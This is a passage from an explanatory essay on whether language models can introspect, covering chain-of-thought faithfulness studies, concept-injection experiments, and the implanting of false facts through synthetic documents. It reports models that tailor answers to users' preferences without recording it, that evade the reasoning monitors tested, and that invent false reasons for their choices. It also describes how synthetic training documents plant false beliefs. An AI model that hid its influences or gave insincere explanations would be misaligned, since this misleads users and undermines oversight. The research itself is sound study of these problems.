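The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also tried a method that first searched for telltale phrases and referred only the unclear cases to three other models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent, and a rate of 97.3 percent instead of 53.9 for the professor's opinion. Much of this difference probably comes from chains of thought that mention the professor but then justify the answer as if her opinion had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers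 similarly knew where the stockings lay but denied that the position had affected their choice.

In some of the apparent omissions, the hint may have had no influence to report. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so a model might have switched to the hinted answer by chance.

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the models had to choose one of four options, and a short reply to such a question will leave out most of the reasoning, including parts unrelated to the hint.

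### Preferences in emails and messages

The most recent measurements, from August 2026, involve a less obvious kind of influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models clues about what the user would like to hear (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*). In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clue shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. The clue was either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails the model looked up. Some clues stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from things like old messages and browsing history.

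The researchers then took the answers that matched the preference and counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, these records were more common when the clue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and up to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They were also more common for every model when the clue stated the preference outright.

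Instructions did little to fix this. When the researchers told models to say where each piece of information came from and how it had shaped the answer, the gap in unrecorded tailoring between tools and messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because they became less open about clues in the user's message. Telling models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning had only small, inconsistent effects.

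An answer could match the clue without being tailored to it, because each preference had only two sides. Between 43 and 58 percent of the answers matched the side given in the clue, depending on how the model received the clue. Gema and colleagues left out cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without a clue, but some of the remaining answers would probably have matched anyway. If clues from tools had less effect than clues in messages, more of the matches after them would be accidental and the models would have less tailoring to record, which might explain part of the gap.

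The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to detect tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would have ranked the tailored one higher about 72 percent of the time. Letting it also read the chain of thought improved this by at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the chain of thought but was less accurate overall.

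### Reasoning that matters but leaves things out

A chain of thought can be informative without being a complete or sincere report, much like a bookkeeper's scratch work. Suppose a bookkeeper knows that her employer wants a low figure, so she leaves out some receipts and adds up the rest on scratch paper. The total depends on every line she has written, so an auditor who found a mistake in the addition would know the total was wrong. But the auditor couldn't learn from the paper why some receipts are missing. The paper isn't a lie either, because she wrote it to get the total, not to tell anyone what she was doing.

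Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing the steps. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions an experiment that used activations to show that some models had settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning for it.

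In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted new reasoning instead. They used three open models because the developers of closed ones don't make the full reasoning public. They asked the models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The models nearly always included Einstein in that list. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, giving a reason to leave him out. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and others were absurd, such as that he was human and the model hated humans.

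Across 50 such questions, the expected item had appeared in more than 99 percent of the lists. After an absurd reason, it appeared in 26 percent of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8 percent of those from two Qwen models. So the content of the reasoning can greatly affect the answer.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models often made up a new reason, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. The figures show how often they gave the inserted reason as their own:

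| Model | Absurd reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The disclosure rates for mild reasons are probably too low. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question even when the model had included the item, which DeepSeek-R1 did 44 percent of the time after a mild reason. If none of its replies in those cases counted as disclosure, its disclosure rate for lists that left the item out would be about 63 percent. The same correction hardly changes the rates for absurd reasons.

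These models had a better chance of answering correctly than Claude did with its sum, because the reason was available in words. One reply referred to an instruction in the model's "private" reasoning that the user couldn't see. The low rates for absurd reasons therefore seem more likely to come from insincerity, or from training that discourages models from saying hateful things, than from a lack of access to the reasons. Hao and colleagues favour insincerity as the explanation, because they found activity associated with deception while the models were inventing reasons.

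For anyone reading a chain of thought, this means that an admission is much better evidence than silence. Suppose, for illustration, that a hint influences 30 percent of a model's answers. The model admits this 70 percent of the time when it happens, and wrongly claims it in 1 percent of the other cases. If the chain of thought admits the influence, the probability that there was one is

> 0.30 × 0.70 / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

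If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint influenced the answer is still about 0.11. For a model that discloses the influence only 25 percent of the time, a disclosure is almost as convincing, giving a probability of 0.91. But if that model doesn't mention the hint, the probability is about 0.25, only slightly below the initial 0.30.

### Training models to explain their choices

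If models explain themselves badly because they learned to do it from other people's explanations, training them on correct explanations of their own choices might help. To do this, researchers need to know the correct explanations. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by choosing the models' reasons for them.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, for such things as floor area and ceiling height, and always picked the option with the higher weighted score. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated from these the weights the models were using. The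 estimates correlated with the original weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely learned them.

Next, the researchers told the models to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two flats and to state how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models did this in separate conversations, so they couldn't look back at their choices. The stated weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations for the same models were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people want in a flat doesn't explain the result.

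The researchers then gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters as examples of good answers, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The improvement also extended to 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained into the models. When GPT-4o chose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, it used whatever weights it already associated with him. For weights like these, training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

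The last result is the most useful in practice but also the easiest to explain without self-knowledge. The weights a model already has for Jean Valjean probably reflect common sense about what he would like, so common sense might also be enough to guess them. The training may also have taught the models how to fill in the form, for instance that a weight can be negative. Plunkett and colleagues could test this by having a different model guess the weights and seeing whether it did as well, which is the comparison Nisbett and Wilson asked for.

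Plunkett and colleagues allow that learning to choose like Macbeth may also have made the models tend to describe his preferences correctly, even if they don't inspect how they choose. They also tested only how models weigh features, so we can't infer that the same training would get Claude to describe its two paths for addition. But someone who only wants to know why a model recommended one loan over another may not care how it arrives at an accurate answer.

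### How far the comparison with people goes

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models were about as accurate as the people in the best human study, where the correlation was roughly 0.80. Those people had no training on correct answers, though.

Claude's account of its sum resembles the shoppers' praise for the weave of identical stockings. Both explanations were fluent and plausible, and someone who knew nothing about the particular case could have given either one. Most people would say that 36 and 59 make 95 because you carry the 1. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, Claude's explanation is therefore no evidence that it has access to how it adds, and it wouldn't have been even if Claude had carried the 1. This supports treating a model's explanation of its reasoning as a guess until someone has shown that it is more accurate than an outsider's.

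It gives no reason to expect models to be wrong about the same things as people, or equally often. A shopper who guesses why she chose something uses ideas about people, and these will often be right about her because she is a person. A woman who learned to carry at school and says that she carried the 1 may well have done so. Claude borrowed its explanation from people, who mostly learned to add in a different way than it did. Its explanation could therefore be wrong for every sum it does without writing out the steps, and training on more human explanations would make it more fluent but no more accurate.

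The cause of the error may also be easier to remove in a model. A person may be unable to recall something she never attended to. But when Claude writes its explanation, the network can still draw on activations from the tokens where it worked out the sum, so it may have some information about the two paths. Its training did not reward it for using that information. Researchers could test whether a retrained model did use it by altering one of the paths and seeing whether the explanation changed along with the answer.

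## A word planted in a model's activations: does the report depend on the state?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on several Claude models, using single words instead of arithmetic. He added the pattern for a word such as "dust" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The word appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model can't find it by reading. Lindsey knows which word he added regardless of what the model says, just as the experimenter with the photographs knew which face each person had chosen.

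### How concept injection works

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and records its activations just before it starts to answer. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. This leaves a list of numbers, the concept vector, for whatever is distinctive about dust.
2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials. He asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
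3. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, he multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, which is one of the network's successive stages of computation.
4. He compares the answers with those the model gives when he adds nothing.

The experimenter has to assume that the vector represents dust. But he can check this without asking the model about itself, because adding the vector at a high enough strength makes the model start talking about dust.

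Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning it. Another Claude model did the grading. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

A "yes" from this model is therefore much better evidence than a "no". With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent, so a "yes" is at least six times as likely with an injection as without one. If the researcher injects a word half the time, a "yes" makes an injection at least 87 percent probable. If we treat every failure as a "no", a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

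In some failed trials, the injected word affected what the model wrote even though the model denied detecting one. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, and then corrected itself. Lindsey didn't count such cases as successes, because by then the model could have read the word in its own answer.

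The successful answers also contained many details that nobody can check, such as a comparison of the experience to someone switching on a light in a dark room full of tools. Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated, since the experiment confirms only that there was an injection and what it was about.

### Four criteria

According to Lindsey, a model shows introspective awareness when it describes its internal state in a way that meets four criteria:

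1. Accuracy. The description is true.
2. Grounding. It depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality. The influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation. The model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't merely put the state into words.

A model may correctly call itself a neural network only because its developers trained it to say so. That description is accurate but not grounded. If a researcher makes a model obsessed with some topic, the model might recognise the obsession after reading a few sentences of its own output. That description would be grounded but not internal, since anyone reading the same sentences could reach the same conclusion.

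The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while altering its activations to make it likely to write "love". It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because that is now the most probable word. The answer would be right, but the model would have recognised nothing about itself before finishing the sentence. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether there is an injected thought at all, since being more likely to write the injected word doesn't by itself produce a "yes". He accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

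One simpler explanation for a "yes" is that the injection might make the model more likely to agree with anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. In some open models, however, *Introspection or entropy?* found that injections also raised the probability of "yes" to questions like "Is the Earth flat?" *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and likewise traced part of its apparent success on yes-or-no questions to a general shift towards "yes", although the effect persisted in a harder test with ten sentences.

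An urge to talk about dust might also lead the model to say "yes" because that answer lets it bring up the subject. So Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could now mention dust either way, but it still detected 18 percent of the injections in 50 trials.

The model apparently has to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. People avow beliefs without first being told what a belief would be like, so the reports differ from avowals in this respect.

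Another of Lindsey's experiments is more like asking a person whether they meant what they said. He wrote the word "bread", which had nothing to do with the conversation, as the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" vector into its activations before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the oddness of the reply can't explain the difference. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. That judgment can be wrong, since with the injection the model accepted a reply that Lindsey had written.

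### When the answer is no but the activations differ

A model may still have information about an injected concept when it answers that nothing was injected. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues showed this in *Latent Introspection* (2026), using the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They wrote a short exchange in advance and injected a concept while the model processed it. Then they stopped the injection and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. A language model stores some intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When they asked the question, these stored results were the only trace of the injection.

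When they asked the question alone, the probability that the model would say yes was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. They then preceded the question with a document that explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability of a yes rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one.

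Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which word that layer would predict. Injected and normal runs began to differ around layer 48 of 64. After an injection, "yes" was close to certain around layer 60, but its probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, and without the document the model's final output was "no".

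The lens measures how strongly the model leans towards a word, not whether it recognises that anything has happened, so the result doesn't show that the model knew about the injection and lied. But information about the injection had clearly reached the place where the answer was forming. The assumption of access (assumption 3) therefore seems to have held better than the assumption that only the state causes the words (assumption 4). Training to deny having inner states might explain the late drop, though the experiment doesn't identify its cause.

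Several results count against the idea that the document helped by informing the model. A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, with no explanation of how, gave an accuracy of 68 to 84 percent, where guessing would give 50. The best result came when meaningless filler text preceded the vague question. Falsely telling the model that someone had altered its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. For Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A single prompt is therefore a poor measure of what a model can report.

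Some of the shift may not be specific to introspection either, because injections may affect any answer the model is uncertain about. They hardly changed the Qwen model's answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest shift on the question about injections was 39.1 points, but with some prompts the answers to the confusing questions shifted more.

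That wouldn't explain how the researchers could often tell which concept they had injected. They gave the model a list of nine concepts and used the lens to see which scored highest near the end of the network. With the best prompt, this method identified "programming" in 99.9 percent of cases and "death" in 89 percent, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

### Noticing that something is wrong

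Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models detect injections by noticing that something is unusual without identifying the cause, much as a dinner guest can feel strange without knowing whether somebody drugged his wine or told him an upsetting story. Lindsey ran only normal and injected trials, so "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials.

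They therefore added trials in which they tampered only with the text, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they did fairly well on Lindsey's original task but often called these new trials injections, which isn't surprising because they had no way to say that the prompt was odd. But they still did badly when the researchers added that option. Llama's accuracy fell to near chance, and it mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Google's Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test and failed the new one.

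Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, because outsiders can't alter its activations. Claude also named the planted word in the trials that Lindsey counted, and a general sense that something is wrong wouldn't supply that word. But two simple mechanisms could together produce such a report. An unusual state might produce the "yes", and the planted word, already more likely than usual, might then follow "it is about". Lindsey's other results are consistent with this. When he injected random patterns at a much higher strength, the model still reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, though such patterns have no known meaning.

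They set two conditions for any test of introspection. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states and not just on what anyone could learn from the input. Concept injection meets this condition by design. The other, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation *about* the model's own states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network exceeded a limit. Even if it were very reliable, they would say it wasn't monitoring itself. Similarly, a model that calls a film review positive uses its own representation of the review's tone, but nobody thinks it is reporting on that representation.

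The experiment with altered prompts doesn't test the second condition. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a model could pass the experiment by learning the telltale signs of an injection, or fail it while monitoring its states without knowing where they came from. The results show that these models can't reliably tell an injection from a strange instruction, but not that they have no access to their states. Likewise, the guest who says "I feel strange" is reporting his own condition correctly, even if he is wrong about the wine.

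### Tracing the report through the network

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) take that side of the argument in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They hold that detecting an internal change can be introspection if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model's own output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their study, published in September, examines how three small open models detect such changes. Each prompt contained ten marked tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, without changing the text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing and nobody had to interpret a free-form reply.

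| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in trial runs, so the figures for ordinary concepts would be lower. Performance also depended on the labels: when the positions were labelled with digits in random order, Llama correctly said "none" in only 13 percent of the trials without an injection. Still, a bias towards "yes" can't explain how the models found the right position. The size of the disturbance can't explain it either, because random patterns of the same size left accuracy below chance. Putting the concept's name into the text without an injection also failed to lead the models to the right position. Oddities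 in the text therefore don't always have the same effect as an injection, although one stray word is a much weaker influence than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible among its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A group of 32 "gate" heads influences whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help determine which position it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a normal run, the models reported fewer injections. When they injected a concept at one position and redirected the router heads to another, the models most often named the second position, though Gemma did so less consistently. Redirecting the router heads is a simple version of the operation Bogardus imagined, in which a neurosurgeon makes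 someone's introspection give the wrong answer.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found two stages. One set of features produces the answer "no" by default, and earlier features that respond to the injection suppress that set. Detection was strongest when a model answered as the assistant its developers had trained it to be, and they conclude that this later training does more to bring out the ability than the original training on text. Lindsey's results are consistent with this, since models without the later training raised so many false alarms that they did no better than chance.

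These results show that the reports depend on internal changes through a route that researchers can trace and interrupt. They don't show that the models represent their states *as* their own, which Singh and colleagues require, but the dependence matters more to someone hearing the report.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks explanations other than introspection account for much of the apparent success. He also examined how training models to deny having mental states affects their answers. The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models like Claude, which only their developers can test in this way, and Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that these models are different. That is a fair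 demand, but a failure in a small open model is weak evidence about a much more capable one, and Lindsey's figures are for 2025 models, which Anthropic has since surpassed.

### What should count as introspection

Part of the dispute is about the word "introspection". People care about the word because, as *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes, better evidence that a new system introspects may lead us to think it more likely that the system is conscious and to rely more on what it says about its feelings.

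In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose an undemanding definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the description. They deny that a model's account of its "creative" writing process qualifies, but they are more favourable to a model's estimate of its own temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of tokens. The model writes a sentence, assesses how odd it is, and estimates the temperature from that, so the setting influences the estimate through the sentence.

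Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too easy to meet. They count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the internal state than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and one asked for a "factual" sentence reported a low one. These reports fail the stricter standard because another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well. Nisbett and Wilson applied nearly the same standard to people.

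The blogger Grace Kind adds that researchers can make a model appear to have written a sentence it didn't write. If they run it at a high temperature but insert "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" as its output, its method would presumably give the wrong temperature. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that their definition drops the usual requirement that introspection be immediate and privileged.

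Claude's correct detections meet the undemanding definition. Whether they meet Song's definition depends on who the third party is. A user who sees only the conversation cannot tell which word Lindsey planted. A researcher who can record the activations could compare them with those from a normal run and find the injection far more reliably than Claude does. Aoki and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying an observer who knows only the model's input and output.

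They use that standard to test whether models can *control* their internal states. Lindsey had reported that a model's activations represent a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when the model is told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence than when it is told not to. But the prompt in that test names the target. Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the models received a score calculated from their activations, for instance from how positive a probe judged the activations to be. The models had to raise the score without knowing what it measured. When the hidden target was positive sentences, the activations became more positive over time, but they also did when the score rewarded negativity or was random. Across all the tests, any real control was small and inconsistent.

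In an older experiment, from 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted itself better, and still did so after further training changed its behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks.

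Singh and colleagues agree that the experiment shows privileged access but deny that it shows second-order computation, because the first model may simply have simulated its own answer, a possibility Binder and colleagues had also raised. A man who wants to know whether he would laugh at a joke can tell himself the joke. He will predict better than a friend who has only heard him laugh at other jokes, because he has exactly the right sense of humour, but he needn't observe anything about his mind. Singh and colleagues also note that the models learned the skill from special training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models have it.

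Simulation is good enough for someone who only wants to know what a model will do. It is also very close to Byrne's account of how people know their beliefs, in which a person learns what she believes about the weather by considering the weather, not her own mind.

### From a planted word to a belief

A successful detection is evidence for assumption 3, access, but only for one kind of state, a concept that is unusually active for a moment. "Dust" is not a belief, because it can't be true or false, and a model with "dust" in its activations needn't believe anything about dust. Injections also never happen in ordinary use, and a model could detect disturbances like this without having access to the states that normally produce its answers.

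Failing to detect an injection would not discredit a model's reports of its beliefs either. Suppose, when researchers made Claude answer "Sacramento" in the Dallas example, they had also asked what it believed the capital was, and it had said "I believe it's Sacramento" without any sign of noticing a change. That answer would be a failure by Lindsey's standard, but it would correctly report what Claude was then relying on.

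Singh and colleagues describe a direct test of models' reports about their beliefs, conducted by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The researchers gave models false information about facts they knew, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured from the activations how strongly each answer was represented and sorted the results into three groups. The models then had to predict the group from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time about the strength of the true answer and 54 percent about the false one. But a simple classifier that received only the initial representations of words like "France" and "Rome", and never saw the conflicting information, scored 50 and 55 percent. The classifier also did better than Gemma 3 27B. The models may therefore have been using properties of the words, such as how common they are, rather than their own beliefs.

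Training a model to report its confidence may work better, depending on what one wants to know. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions like those they were trained on, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. This disappoints Yax and colleagues, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer will report high confidence. But for someone who wants to know what a model believes, rather than whether it is right, consistency is more relevant.

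Lasting preferences are more like beliefs than a planted word is, and a model can act on one long before it can describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with invented characters on open models. Partway through training, Qwen3 32B's choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports of the weights behind its choices were poor (0.25). After more training of the same kind, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

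Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish a report's accuracy from its grounding. To look for grounding, they compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.34 in 32 accurate models and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports drew on the same stored information as the choices. However, the researchers built all the accurate models on the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the measure may partly reflect some other difference between the stages.

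To extend these methods to "I believe that *p*", researchers would need to change what a model believes and confirm the change without asking it, by checking whether it relies on *p* in other answers and tasks. Its report should change along with this behaviour, in ordinary conversations as well as artificial ones. To claim privileged access, they would also have to show that an outsider who saw the same text could not predict the reported belief equally well. They would also need to show that the report doesn't just follow whatever concept is active in the model. They could inject "Sydney" into a model that still treats Canberra as the capital when it plans a visit to Australia's parliament. If the model then said it believed Sydney was the capital, the injection would have changed its report without changing its belief.

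## A false fact trained into a model: is saying it believing it?

Most recipes bake a cake at about 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to say that professional bakers use 450°F. The training changed the model's weights, so the false temperature turns up in new conversations too. To test whether the model believed it or had only learned to say it, the researchers also gave it tasks where the temperature mattered but nobody had asked about it, such as writing software for a smart oven.

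### Three ways to implant a fact

For each of 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, and they tried to implant the fact in three ways.

1. Prompting. They put the fact in the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive versions, and they kept the most effective one. The weights stay as they were.
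2. Direct editing. A method called AlphaEdit finds a layer where the model seems to store an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F. It then calculates a change to the weights there that leads to 450°F instead. The method works on single sentences, so they had to cut each description into one-sentence claims.
3. Training on synthetic documents. Claude wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and so on that treat the fact as true. The researchers mixed these with as many ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text, as its developers had done originally. The documents for one fact cost about $80.

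The documents don't have to look trustworthy. Removing every named expert and institution made little difference. The researchers also put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened the training's effect only for the most absurd facts. Mandelbaum similarly holds that people store "dogs are made of paper" even as they reject it. But the training failed completely when it consisted of conversations in which the model was told to *pretend* that the fact was true, so the model can learn to play along with a claim without absorbing it.

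### Using the fact and defending it

By Slocum and colleagues' definition, a model deeply believes a fact if it uses the fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents what it learned in its original training.

To test whether the model would use the false fact, the researchers asked it for oven software or a web page with a recipe. They also asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for rough estimates, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers that didn't clearly fit either. To test whether the false fact would withstand challenge, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense,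 asked it to find the error in a text containing the fact, or had Claude argue against the fact for four turns.

Direct editing did badly on nearly all of this, often changing only one consequence of a fact. Prompted models used the false facts readily but tended to give them up under pressure. One false fact was that Kansas voters passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, by 52 to 48. In reality, 59 percent voted against it. When the researchers told the models to answer with what they actually believed, not what they had been taught, the prompted model said the amendment had failed, while the model trained on documents still said it had passed.

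That instruction is odd to give a language model, because everything it knows was taught to it. Other results are better evidence that the model trained on documents isn't pretending. When a false answer could cause someone real harm, a model told to pretend often dropped the false fact, but the trained model kept to it much more, at least for the more plausible facts. The researchers also let another trained model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it abandoned the false fact in at most 10 percent of cases. In one case it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

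How well the training worked depended on the fact:

| False fact | Used in related tasks | Survives challenge | A strict probe can tell it from truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd (gravity follows an inverse-cube law) | Less often | Often not | Yes |
| Subtle (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Event the model had read about (the Kansas vote) | Usually | Usually | For 2 of 5 facts |
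| Event after its training data ends (Trump dropped his 2025 tariffs within days) | Usually | Usually | No |

Surviving a challenge may not count in favour of belief. On Moran's account, a person who believes something should give it up when she has good reason to, and some of Claude's arguments were presumably good. The trained models accepted the false fact much less often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But when the search returned a false account, the untrained model moved about as far in the wrong direction. Both respond to what looks authoritative, so the implanted facts behave much like the things the model already knew. The researchers wanted this comparison, but it can't show that either kind of state is a belief.

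### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers give a model a few hundred statements that they know to be true or false and record its activations at the end of each. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups. Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression:

> P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a weight, and *b* is a constant. The probe's only input is the activations. If it also separates true from false statements that it wasn't trained on, the activations must carry information about which statements are true, or about something correlated with truth.

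The second possibility was a problem early on. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported very accurate probes, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would give. Accuracy fell even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why a bigger collection of statements may not solve the problem. Researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, but nearly all of these are also easy to check online and widely believed, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties.

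Probes have improved since. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for patterns that still hold when statements are negated, and checked that altering them changes a model's verdicts. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 statements about whether something was, for example, a company or a plant, and confirmed that it worked on other sets of simple statements. Implanted facts also allow a better test because they separate what is true from what the model has learned, so a probe that marks the implanted claim "cakes bake at 450°F" as true is not detecting truth.

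A fact passed only if the probe marked the false version as true and the true version as false. Facts from document training mostly passed, apart from the most absurd. Facts that appeared only in the prompt also mostly passed, even though models often abandon them when told to use common sense. So the probe probably detects what the model is treating as correct at that moment, whether or not the model would keep asserting it when challenged.

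For the stricter test in the table, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and looked for any single pattern that would separate the false facts from truths. They included true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic documents. The probe caught most of the false facts, but that doesn't mean the model disbelieved them. The researchers found that the probe relied on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the tone in which the model learned the facts.

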